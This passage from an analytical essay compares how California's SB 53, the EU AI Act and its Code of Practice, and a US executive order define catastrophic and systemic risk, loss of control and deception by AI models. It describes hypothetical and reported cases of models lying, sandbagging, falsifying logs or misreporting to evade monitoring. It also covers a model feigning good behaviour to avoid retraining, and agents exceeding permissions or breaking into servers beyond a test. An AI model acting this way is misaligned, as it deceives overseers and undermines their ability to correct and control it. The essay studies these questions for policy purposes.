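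The argument applies better to SB 53 than to SB 1047. Besides listing specific harms, SB 1047 covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so an official who couldn't prove $500 million of damage might have tried to use that provision instead. SB 53 has no such provision, and it gives a number for casualties.

Thresholds also let people support a law without agreeing about extinction. The September analysis reports that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the evidence was limited. A legislator who dismisses extinction as science fiction may still want companies to assess whether their models could help someone kill more than 50 people. SB 53's supporters included labour unions and children's advocates as well as AI safety groups, although they may have had other reasons for supporting it.

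Critics can reply that the thresholds for deaths and damage are mainly useful after a disaster, when investigators can count both. SB 53's main duties apply beforehand, when the dispute is about probability, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a related complaint about the "inherently subjective nature" of the terms in the whistleblower provisions, which protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

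That complaint is partly right. Two honest experts could agree that a model might help someone make a weapon and still disagree about whether the risk was material. But the thresholds already set how bad an outcome must be, so the experts only have to judge how likely it is and how much the model would contribute to it. Courts make similar judgments about factories, drugs and dams.

### What the numbers discard

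People who worry about existential risk consider extinction different in kind from other disasters, a distinction that a threshold of 51 deaths does not capture. The survivors of an attack that kills a million people can bury the dead, rebuild and change the law, but extinction leaves no one to do so and means that no later generations will live.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could affect how companies spend their money. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two projects. One would greatly reduce the chance of an accident that kills 60 people, and the other would slightly reduce the chance of losing control of a system that could kill everyone. Someone who gave extinction enough weight would choose the second. SB 53 gives the developer no reason to prefer it, and might even discourage it, because the 60-death accident is easier to foresee and a reduction in its risk is easier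 to show in a published assessment.

Defenders of the law can answer that a threshold only marks where scrutiny starts, and doesn't imply that all harms above it are equally bad. Most sudden routes to extinction would also involve a risk of more than 50 deaths, so a developer that has to look for risks just above that threshold should come across many of the larger ones. A higher threshold would be worse even for people who care only about extinction, because developers would then have to report only on dangers that are very difficult to foresee or prove.

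This answer works for an engineered virus, which could kill 51 people or everyone by the same mechanism, but not for the gradual loss of human influence, which no casualty threshold would cover. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 would bring in more accidents and attacks, but still not that loss. Covering it would require a different kind of definition, perhaps one based on how much society depends on AI systems and whether people can still replace them.

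## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to try to prevent "systemic risk", which includes negative effects on "the society as a whole". It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for these harms. The term could in principle cover the gradual loss of human influence that California's SB 53 leaves out, but the Act narrows it by tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to the EU market.

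### Banks, platforms and AI models

Financial regulators use the term systemic risk for the danger that one bank's failure will lead to others. A failed bank may be unable to repay the banks that lent it money, which can cause some of them to fail too and lead worried customers to withdraw their savings from banks that had been sound. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures spread through the whole financial system. An EU regulation of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy.

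In finance, systemic risk depends as much on the links between institutions as on their size. A medium-sized bank that hundreds of others rely on for payments may pose more systemic risk than a larger one that deals mostly with its own depositors.

Other fields later borrowed the idea. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes a 2003 OECD report that applied it to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. His example is air travel, which helps rescuers reach a disaster but also helped COVID-19 spread.

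The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses the phrase without defining it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four groups of harms, which Hacker and colleagues summarise:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- threats to civic debate, elections and public security
- harms related to gender-based violence, public health and minors

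None of these requires a chain of failures. A video platform that recommends self-harm videos to teenagers may pose a systemic risk even if every other platform works normally. The risk depends on how dangerous the content is and how many people see it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes a study of Russian disinformation, published by the European Commission, that considered both factors together. In that study, the more dangerous the content was, the smaller the audience it needed to reach a systemic level.

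| | Financial regulation | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Links between institutions | A very large platform or search engine | Capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What makes it systemic | Failure spreads through the financial system | Listed social harms, on a service with great reach | Significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale |
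| Example | One bank's default brings down others | Recommendations spread falsehoods about an election | A model helps novices to make a weapon |

### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. A program that ranks job applicants was high-risk because it affects people's careers. This approach doesn't suit a model that can rank applicants, write poems and find flaws in software. Kutterer recounts how EU governments first excluded general-purpose AI and then included it. But their joint position, agreed in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have let a developer avoid regulation by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

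The European Parliament's stricter text of June 2023 would have required developers of all foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks.

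Under the compromise, developers of all general-purpose models had to provide documentation, but only those whose models posed "systemic risk" had to assess and reduce risks. Kutterer, who worked from a leaked draft of 7 December, compares these two tiers to the DSA, which also has duties for all platforms and extra ones for the largest. She compares the developer's right to contest the classification to a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology companies. She thinks the deadline, the public debate about existential risk and the resemblance to the DSA's systemic risks all probably influenced the result. This is an informed guess, since she cites no record of the negotiators' reasons.

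The wording changed again after the compromise. In the draft as Kutterer describes it, a systemic risk had to have a significant impact on the market because of its reach *and* have negative effects on public health, safety or the other listed interests. The final Act replaced "and" with "or", so a model that very few people use can now pose a systemic risk.

### What the definition requires

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" using terms defined elsewhere in the same article. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act sets no minimum probability or severity.

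A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. Danger isn't part of this definition, so a model could meet it by being the best in the world at mathematics and literary translation.

"Specific" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret. Kutterer considers the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, including bias, disinformation, privacy violations and help with weapons. Most had already appeared in smaller models. One exception was that people could connect GPT-4 to other tools to find dangerous alternatives to what its safeguards blocked. If "specific" means that a risk occurs only in the most advanced models, the definition covers very little.

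Hacker and colleagues consider two other readings. Under the broader one, a risk qualifies if it comes from any ability of advanced models, even one that older models share. This would include ordinary text generation, and so false statements and discrimination. They would like the law to be this broad, but conclude that the text supports a narrower reading, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an older model gives a novice a one-in-10,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and a new model raises it to one in 100. The type of risk is the same, but the new model's level of risk is specific to its capabilities.

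The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects that have already occurred or that someone could reasonably foresee. The effects that count are those on fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole. Because foreseeable effects count, the Commission doesn't have to wait for harm to occur before it acts.

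Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which consists of the model's developer, the companies that build products on the model and their customers. If 5,000 companies use the same model to screen job applicants, one flaw in it could affect all their decisions. This part of the definition is the closest to the financial meaning, although here the failure spreads from one shared supplier rather than from company to company.

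### Classification under Article 51 and Annex XIII

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Developers mostly encounter this test through the presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have such capabilities. The second is for the Commission to designate a model because it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the first group.

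For such a designation, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) quotes most of them, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the types of input and output, and the model's autonomy and ability to learn new tasks. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Carey also lists the number of registered end-users and objects that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. Officials would have to decide for themselves whether a modest model with 50,000 business customers matters more than a highly capable one with ten.

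The first route depends only on a model's capabilities, even though the category is named after a risk. Read literally, it includes a model whose safeguards leave it posing almost no danger. Hacker and colleagues reject this reading and argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Their interpretation would let developers rely on safeguards, which Biden's executive order ruled out for dual-use foundation models. The Commission seems closer to the literal reading, because its description of how developers can contest a classification focuses on whether the model matches the most advanced ones.

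### How a dangerous model can leave the category

The Act measures a model's capabilities against those of other models. Like other relative definitions of the frontier, this lets a developer argue that its model should leave the category once newer models overtake it, even if the model can still guide a novice through making a pathogen. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalled and dozens of models performed about equally well, nobody could tell which of them counted as the most advanced.

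A risk can also stop counting as systemic once weaker models pose it too. If small, cheap models could give the same guidance by 2028, the risk would be about as high in ordinary models as in advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues' reading implies that the risk would then no longer be "specific" to high-impact capabilities and so would not be systemic, however severe it was. SB 53 avoids this problem because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that other foundation models provide the same information.

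Models may stay in the category for longer than the definition suggests. The compute threshold doesn't rise automatically, so a model above it remains covered until the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the developer's arguments. The Commission could also designate a model that newer ones have surpassed because of its impact.

But the European Commission intends the category to change as models advance. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that officials may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". If the required capabilities stayed at their 2023 level, the category would eventually include nearly every general-purpose model, and the AI Office would have to supervise many companies with unremarkable models. However, models that are no longer among the most advanced can still be unsafe.

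### Three test cases

The first example is a world-leading biology model that its developer licenses to only 40 European research institutes. Its capabilities put it in the systemic-risk category under Article 51. It also seems to meet most of the definition in Article 3(65), because a dishonest employee or a thief could use it to cause an epidemic. Under the December 2023 draft, the developer could have argued that the model had no reach. Now it could only argue that a risk confined to 40 customers can't spread "at scale across the value chain". Whether that argument works depends on whether "scale" refers to the number of customers or to the potential harm.

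Suppose a cheap chatbot has 300 million users, is two years behind the best models, was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and often gives bad medical advice. It doesn't have high-impact capabilities, so it would count as a systemic-risk model only if the European Commission designated it as one because of its impact. The number of users is one of the criteria, and under Annex XIII, the chatbot is presumed to have a high market impact if at least 10,000 of them are registered businesses in the EU. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says systemic risks come from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact".

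The developer could reply that under Article 3(65) a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the chatbot lacks. That definition is hard to reconcile with the words "or an impact" in Article 51. The Commission's interpretation gives those words an effect but stretches the definition. The developer's interpretation follows the definition, but it would mean that the number of users, one of the criteria in Annex XIII, hardly matters.

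The DSA may cover such a chatbot if it is part of a very large platform. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA should generally count as having met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

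The last case is a model that is far more capable than any on sale and that its developer uses only for its own AI research. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), also excludes research, testing and development before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, treats the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market. A model that its developer never supplies to anyone therefore seems to fall outside the Act, however capable it is.

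Recital 97 complicates this conclusion. As reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, it exempts purely internal use of a company's own model only if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. If the model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the developer sells in Europe, that use may well be essential. The recital also singles out models with systemic risk because of "their potential significantly negative effects", which suggests that the exemption isn't meant for them. But a recital can't extend the Act to activities that an article excludes.

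Kierans and colleagues consider internal use especially dangerous because companies may use their most advanced systems for long periods to build the next ones, with less and less human oversight and without regulators being able to see it. SB 53 requires large developers to assess this risk, so California's law is broader than the EU's on this point.

### How the Code of Practice narrowed the term

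Companies needed more guidance than the definition gave them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Carey describes a consultation with more than a thousand interested parties, including the companies whose models the Code covers. According to Hacker and colleagues, the parties disagreed about whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination, which already affect people but are harder for companies to assess and budget for.

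The resulting compromise is in the Code's first appendix. It acknowledges five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then names four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

All four resemble items in Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Anderljung helped draft the Code, but these concerns were common in AI safety by 2025, so the similarity doesn't show that he supplied the Code's list.

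The Code also requires developers to look beyond the four specified risks for others among the five broad types, considering characteristics such as how quickly a harm would develop and how difficult it would be to reverse. This could bring discrimination back in, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers or the AI Office will give it much attention, because the four named risks are clearly the Code's priority. Carey worries that developers will prefer risks they can measure with technical tests. A company can count the hacking tasks its model completes, but it has no comparable score for damage to democracy.

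The Code is voluntary. A company can follow it to demonstrate compliance, but this doesn't create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the law assumes the company has met its duties. Under Article 55 of the final Act, only harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies draw up, create that presumption. Kutterer's earlier account of the 2023 agreement makes the same distinction, and is more accurate than Hacker and colleagues' claim that signatories who comply with the Code benefit from the presumption. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

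The Code directs companies to look first at four specified risks. Suppose a signatory carefully tests for these but ignores evidence that its model, used in thousands of hiring tools, discriminates against applicants. Following the Code's tests would help show that it had handled the four risks. The Commission could still object that it had neglected another systemic risk if the discrimination met the definition in Article 3(65), which the Code can't amend.

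### Criticisms of the definition

Kutterer calls the definitions tautological and Carey calls them recursive. A model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. Officials can still identify these models by comparing test results, so the definitions aren't strictly circular. But the comparison shows only which models are most capable, not what they might do to anyone, so the category's name implies a danger that the test for membership doesn't measure. Hacker and colleagues propose that the law define systemic risk by its effects on people and institutions, then separately and explicitly limit the extra duties to developers above a certain threshold of compute, capability or company size.

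Their proposal would also restore the financial meaning of "systemic risk", which the Act largely lost when it tied the risk to individual models. Several banks might use different models trained on similar data, all of which recommend selling the same assets on the same day. The resulting crash would be a systemic risk in the original sense, even if no single model was advanced or dangerous. The gradual loss of human influence also fits the Act's definition poorly. It clearly affects "society as a whole", but if it comes from thousands of offices relying on ordinary models, it isn't specific to the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

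Hacker and colleagues also consider the EU-market condition misplaced. A model that secretly changes voters' minds harms democracy, whatever its effect on trade. The Act's legal basis may explain the condition but can't have required it. That basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. The DSA has the same legal basis but doesn't limit systemic risk in this way. Hacker and colleagues suggest interpreting the "Union market" broadly, as a market that the law has built around fundamental rights, so that a serious violation of those rights would count as an impact on the market. This interpretation is reasonable, but a court could object that it makes the condition almost meaningless.

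*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that the Act treats "systemic risk" as a stable regulatory concept, although researchers and policymakers still dispute its meaning. Khutsishvili also objects that the definition makes risk a property of the model, when much of the risk depends on where people use the model and who supervises them. In her view, the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety without engaging with alignment or control. Recital 110 does, however, mention problems of control.

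Bank regulators have decades of crises to study, but Carey describes the risks of AI as still speculative and diffuse. He cites a taxonomy that lists thirteen potential causes and fifty supporting factors. The familiar phrase "systemic risk" may lead the public to assume that officials can measure the risks of AI as they measure a bank's debts.

### The case for a broad term

Lawmakers may have had good reason to leave the term open. In 2023 they knew little about what the next models would do, and a detailed list could have become outdated. Carey describes an EU rule on fishing nets that was meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned it because catching the large fish left a poorer genetic stock. He uses the example to show that law can depend on unsettled science, but it also supports using a definition that isn't tied to one scientific theory. If researchers discovered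 in 2028 that advanced models posed some new danger to public health, the Commission could act on it under Article 3(65), while California's legislature would have to add it to SB 53.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the thresholds and benchmarks up to date, which also helps the law follow the science. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that flexibility may have persuaded legislators to accept the Act's similarly general definition of general-purpose AI.

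Critics disagree about whether the Act is too rigid or too loose. Khutsishvili fears that it fixes its categories too early, while Carey complains that it postpones the real decisions and leaves many of them to the companies. Each is partly right, because the Commission can easily change which models are covered but not which risks count. The Commission would use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and Carey notes that these can't alter essential parts of a law. The requirements that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities and affect the Union market are probably essential, so changing them would take a new law.

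### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act before the Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026, but it left the "systemic risk" category unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, was meant to simplify how the Act takes effect, and the Commission's online copy of Article 51, updated to 27 July, marks no changes.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission fining a developer over systemic risk or designating a model below the compute threshold. Four months is a short time for a formal case, and officials may be settling problems with companies privately. The lack of a record therefore isn't good evidence that developers are complying or that the Commission is reluctant to act.

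The scientific panel can alert the Commission to possible systemic risks. Under Article 68, in AGORA's copy, the panel also advises on classifying models, and its members must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly. If a developer contested a designation, the Commission would have to defend its interpretation of "specific" and "equivalent impact". Companies currently have only guidance and academic argument to rely on for what those terms mean.

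## Loss of control and deception in legal wording

A recital in the preamble to the EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't mention alignment. Biden's executive order, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 contain comparable passages about models that deceive people or escape human control. To apply the order's passage, officials would have to establish what a model can do. The code adds what a model is inclined to do, and SB 53 mostly concerns what it does or might foreseeably do.

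| Text | Wording closest to alignment research | What it describes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | "evasion of human control or oversight" | An ability | Part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | "alignment with human intent" | A source of control problems | Guides interpretation |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 1 | "misalignment with human intent" | An inclination | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties |
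| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Possible conduct | Large developers must assess the risk |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Actual conduct | Developers must report it within 15 days |

### The ability to evade control

The Biden administration's order counted skill at "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" as one sign of a dual-use foundation model. The word "permitting" doesn't specify whether the model or its user does the evading. The drafters presumably meant the model, but a trader who gets a model to write false explanations for a bank's compliance staff also evades human oversight through deception. NTIA adopted the narrower reading, that AI systems might escape human control, and named self-replication alongside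 deception as a way this could happen.

The example requires deception or obfuscation, such as writing code so tangled that no reviewer can follow it. A model that openly locked its operators out of a server would escape their control without doing either. It could still have met the definition, because the order's examples weren't exhaustive, but officials would have had to rely on the general wording on serious risks to security.

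The order also defined AI as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". This definition fits poorly with a model whose training gave it aims nobody chose. AGORA's copy of SB 53 instead refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so a model still counts as AI even if nobody stated its objective.

In 2024 NTIA called the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk. It said that harm from a loss of control would probably require systems with abilities beyond those known at the time, as well as wider permissions and more resources than people were giving them. AI agents could play Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-life tasks. The agency concluded that it could not yet discuss the risk in depth.

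That assessment was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI models instructed to hack in a test went beyond the test and broke into another company's servers, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. But even in 2024, the doubtful evidence was a weak reason to leave the example out of the order. The definition depended on what a model could do, so a model that couldn't evade control didn't qualify under this example, however much people worried about its successors.

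### "Human intent" in the EU texts

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". This wording treats misalignment as a source of control problems, not as a harm in itself. For example, this part of the recital gives no reason to worry about a translation model that drops commas, because developers can still switch it off or retrain it.

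The recital doesn't specify whose intent counts. A court might avoid the problem by focusing on the word "control" and asking who was supposed to be able to stop the model and whether that person could.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's chapter for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, cites Recital 110 as one basis for its four specified risks. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is almost exactly what researchers mean by the term. Such risks "may emerge" from misalignment, deception, self-replication or power-seeking, so misalignment isn't essential. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and it would seem to include a case where a company lost access to the servers running a well-behaved model and couldn't stop it.

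The code also lists ten propensities that can be sources of systemic risk. Among them are misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, and "colluding" with other AI systems. The code puts "colluding", "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, but not "misalignment". The quotation marks may be there to avoid implying that a model has goals as a person does.

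It makes sense to list intent and values separately, because a model that helps a poisoner does what one human intends but violates values that most people hold. A developer that checked only whether its model followed instructions would miss that violation.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the code must consider propensities as well as capabilities. A bad propensity doesn't breach the code by itself, but the developer has to decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

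Under the European Commission's code, tests must minimise the risk that a model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately performing below its ability ("sandbagging"). Testers also need adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The same material would be useful for inferring a model's aims.

Khutsishvili complains that the AI Act doesn't engage with alignment, control or corrigibility, which is a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. The complaint is fair for the Act's articles, but the code comes much closer to addressing corrigibility. Its listed propensities include harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, a standard example of what researchers call incorrigibility.

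The code also handles uncertainty differently from NTIA, which had treated the early state of the technology as a reason to postpone the discussion. In the online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, signatories accept the precautionary principle for risks that available data can't yet fully describe, and they agree to consider where research is heading.

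### Evasion and autonomous crime in SB 53

Under SB 53, one kind of catastrophic risk is that a model could cause mass harm while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". AGORA's copy doesn't define "evading", and the clause doesn't require deception. In ordinary English, the word suggests a purpose. A prisoner carried over the wall by a flood arguably hasn't evaded custody, and a developer could make the same argument about a model that kept running because of a faulty shutdown switch.

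The words "or user" matter when developers and users want different things. If a hospital tells a model to stop adjusting its ventilators, and the model continues because its developer trained it never to interrupt treatment, the model is under the developer's control but not the hospital's. Because the clause uses "or", that could be enough to satisfy it. A model that refuses to help its user make a nerve agent also disobeys, but the refusal is unlikely to contribute to mass deaths, so it wouldn't pose a catastrophic risk.

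SB 53's clause on autonomous crime covers what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". These crimes depend on a state of mind as well as an act. In California, murder generally requires malice, which includes intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life, and theft requires intent to steal. If a bookkeeping model sends $2 billion to the wrong account because of a software error, that would not count as theft under the clause, because a human bookkeeper who carelessly made the same transfer would not have committed theft.

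A court applying the clause could look only at the outward act and ask whether a human who did the same thing with the necessary intention would have committed a crime. That would be easier to prove, but the mistaken transfer would then count as theft. Or the court could look for something in the model that resembles an intention, perhaps in its written reasoning. The clause would then depend on the model's aims, although it appears to be about conduct. SB 53 doesn't specify which interpretation applies. The problem is smaller for cyberattacks because the same clause covers them without reference to any human crime.

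The EU code borrows from human law in a similar way. One of the model propensities it lists is "lawlessness", which the European Commission's text explains as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons". This test is broader than California's because it isn't limited to a few crimes and it sets a standard of care rather than requiring intent. A model that routinely ignored privacy law while doing office work might be lawless under the code but wouldn't have committed any of the crimes listed in SB 53.

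### When a developer must report deception

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide, late amendments added the death or injury requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this narrowing among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. If a model copied itself to outside servers and its developer took a week to regain control, the developer would not have to report the incident under this category unless it caused death or injury.

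The fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, doesn't require harm. A developer has to establish several elements before it knows whether it must report the deception.

SB 53 doesn't define **"deceptive techniques."** "Techniques" suggests a method, such as altering activity logs, more than it suggests a single false sentence. American consumer law can treat a company's claim as deceptive even if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone, so "deceptive" doesn't necessarily imply intention. But the provision covers only techniques that a model uses "to subvert" something, which does suggest a purpose.

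The deception must be **directed at the frontier developer**, so lying to a customer or a state inspector isn't enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a puzzle designed to block bots. When asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. This lie would not meet the requirement because it was directed at the worker rather than the developer.

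**Subverting controls or monitoring.** Controls include limits on a model's network access, and monitoring includes logs and automated reviewers. A model that gives its developer a false reason for recommending a restaurant hasn't subverted either. A failed attempt may still count, because the clause covers using deception "to subvert" the controls and doesn't explicitly require success.

The clause covers only deception that occurs **outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour**. Without this exclusion, a developer that tested hard for deception would have more to report than one that didn't test at all. The exclusion is fairly narrow. If a model falsifies its results in a maths test, the incident could still count, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. But most of the committee's examples of models evading oversight came from experiments, some of them set up to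 see whether a model would misbehave, so much of the evidence behind the clause would not be reportable under it.

A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs "in a manner that demonstrates" materially increased catastrophic risk. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, criticises this condition as one that developers can't judge with confidence.

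A coding agent might disguise a forbidden download as a routine update to finish a task sooner. The developer could say that the software was harmless and that nobody was in danger. The state could reply that a model willing to disguise its activity to save ten minutes might do the same in a far more dangerous situation. Someone deciding between these arguments has to infer from one act how the model is inclined to behave elsewhere.

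SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk either. If the baseline is the developer's most recent risk assessment, which is the natural choice, a developer that had already rated the risk as high could argue that the incident added little, while one that had underestimated the risk would have to report the same incident.

The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so the clause has no effect on a deception the developer never discovers. LawAI recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid the duty to report by not looking. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their approach to identifying incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for detection.

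Developers that follow the European Commission's code must report some events before anyone is hurt. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days to make an initial report. California's SB 53 requires a report of exfiltrated weights only if the exfiltration results in death or bodily injury or also meets the definition of another incident. But the code does not make deception reportable on its own. If a model falsified its logs without causing a breach or another listed harm, its developer might have to report it in California but not in Europe.

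### Aims in the research definitions

Researchers and policy analysts disagree about how broadly to define "misalignment". *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024), a paper on the EU AI Act, describes it as a system's failure to adhere to its intended ethical or operational objectives, with results ranging from inefficiency to catastrophe. *Risk Areas*, an online guide to AGI safety, uses the term only when a system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".

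*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places misalignment on a spectrum. In the worst current cases, a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because doing so advances an objective it was given or learned. A model at the far end would have a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. Studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has such an objective, although models have taken harmful actions associated with that risk.

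Scheming is narrower than misalignment because it requires concealment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a paper with "scheming" in its title, but the committee's own text refers to models that "evade human oversight". SB 53 uses "deceptive techniques", which describes what a model does to its developer but not what the model is trying to achieve.

People can't observe a system's aims directly, but they can sometimes infer them with confidence. The committee describes a program that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. Its developers could tell that it was pursuing points because they had chosen to reward them. Inferring the aims of a large language model is harder, because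 developers train it in several stages on a huge range of text and tasks.

### Mistakes, hidden aims and malicious users

A coding agent misreads an error message and tells its developer that a monitoring program is running when it has crashed. The agent is misaligned in the broad sense, since nobody wanted a false report. It isn't misaligned under the definition in *Risk Areas*, because it didn't knowingly cause harm. It also isn't scheming. It probably hasn't caused a deception incident under SB 53 either, because it didn't make the false report to subvert anything.

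The European Commission's code could treat a factual error as deception if a model kept making it. Its glossary definition covers "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others" and does not mention intention. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that always gives the wrong date for a treaty. The code's rules of interpretation should prevent that result, since they direct signatories to read the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

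SB 53 gives developers a reason to describe any deception by an AI agent as a mistake. An investigator could check whether the errors form a pattern. If the agent misreports only when the truth would lead someone to stop it, a simple misreading is an unlikely explanation.

The opposite problem arises with a model that has acquired a bad aim but behaves perfectly. Its aim, in whatever sense a model can have one, might be to avoid replacement, and it might follow every instruction because misbehaviour would lead its developer to retrain it. This model is misaligned under the usual research definition, and scheming if it conceals its aim, but under the definition in *Risk Areas* it isn't misaligned until it causes harm.

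Under SB 53, there has been no incident that the developer could detect. Someone could argue that the good behaviour is a deceptive technique, but an honest model would behave the same way, so they would need evidence from inside the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is more useful because it covers harm that hasn't happened yet. If the developer's researchers found signs of the hidden aim, those signs might make a future evasion of control foreseeable.

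Biden's order would have covered this model if it was good enough at evading control, but would also have covered an aligned model with the same skill. The EU code is the only one of these texts under which the model's aim matters, because it lists misalignment as a propensity, though the developer would still have to discover the misalignment.

A criminal might tell a model to attack a bank's network and falsify its logs so that the developer's monitors don't notice. Researchers would usually call this misuse. The model isn't scheming, because it is doing what its user wants and has no hidden aim. But it has used deception against its developer to subvert monitoring. If the attack also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, it would be a deception incident under SB 53, which doesn't require the model to have come up with the deception itself.

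An attack that a criminal directs step by step may not count as autonomous. If the criminal gives one instruction and leaves the model to run, the model is probably acting without meaningful supervision, even though its aims are the same in both cases.

It is reasonable for SB 53 to cover a model used by a criminal, since the developer's controls failed regardless of who was responsible. But the reports may be of limited use to researchers. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries with anonymous, aggregated information. If deception incidents doubled, readers of the summaries might not be able to tell whether more models were pursuing aims of their own or more criminals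 were using them.

### Whether conduct is enough

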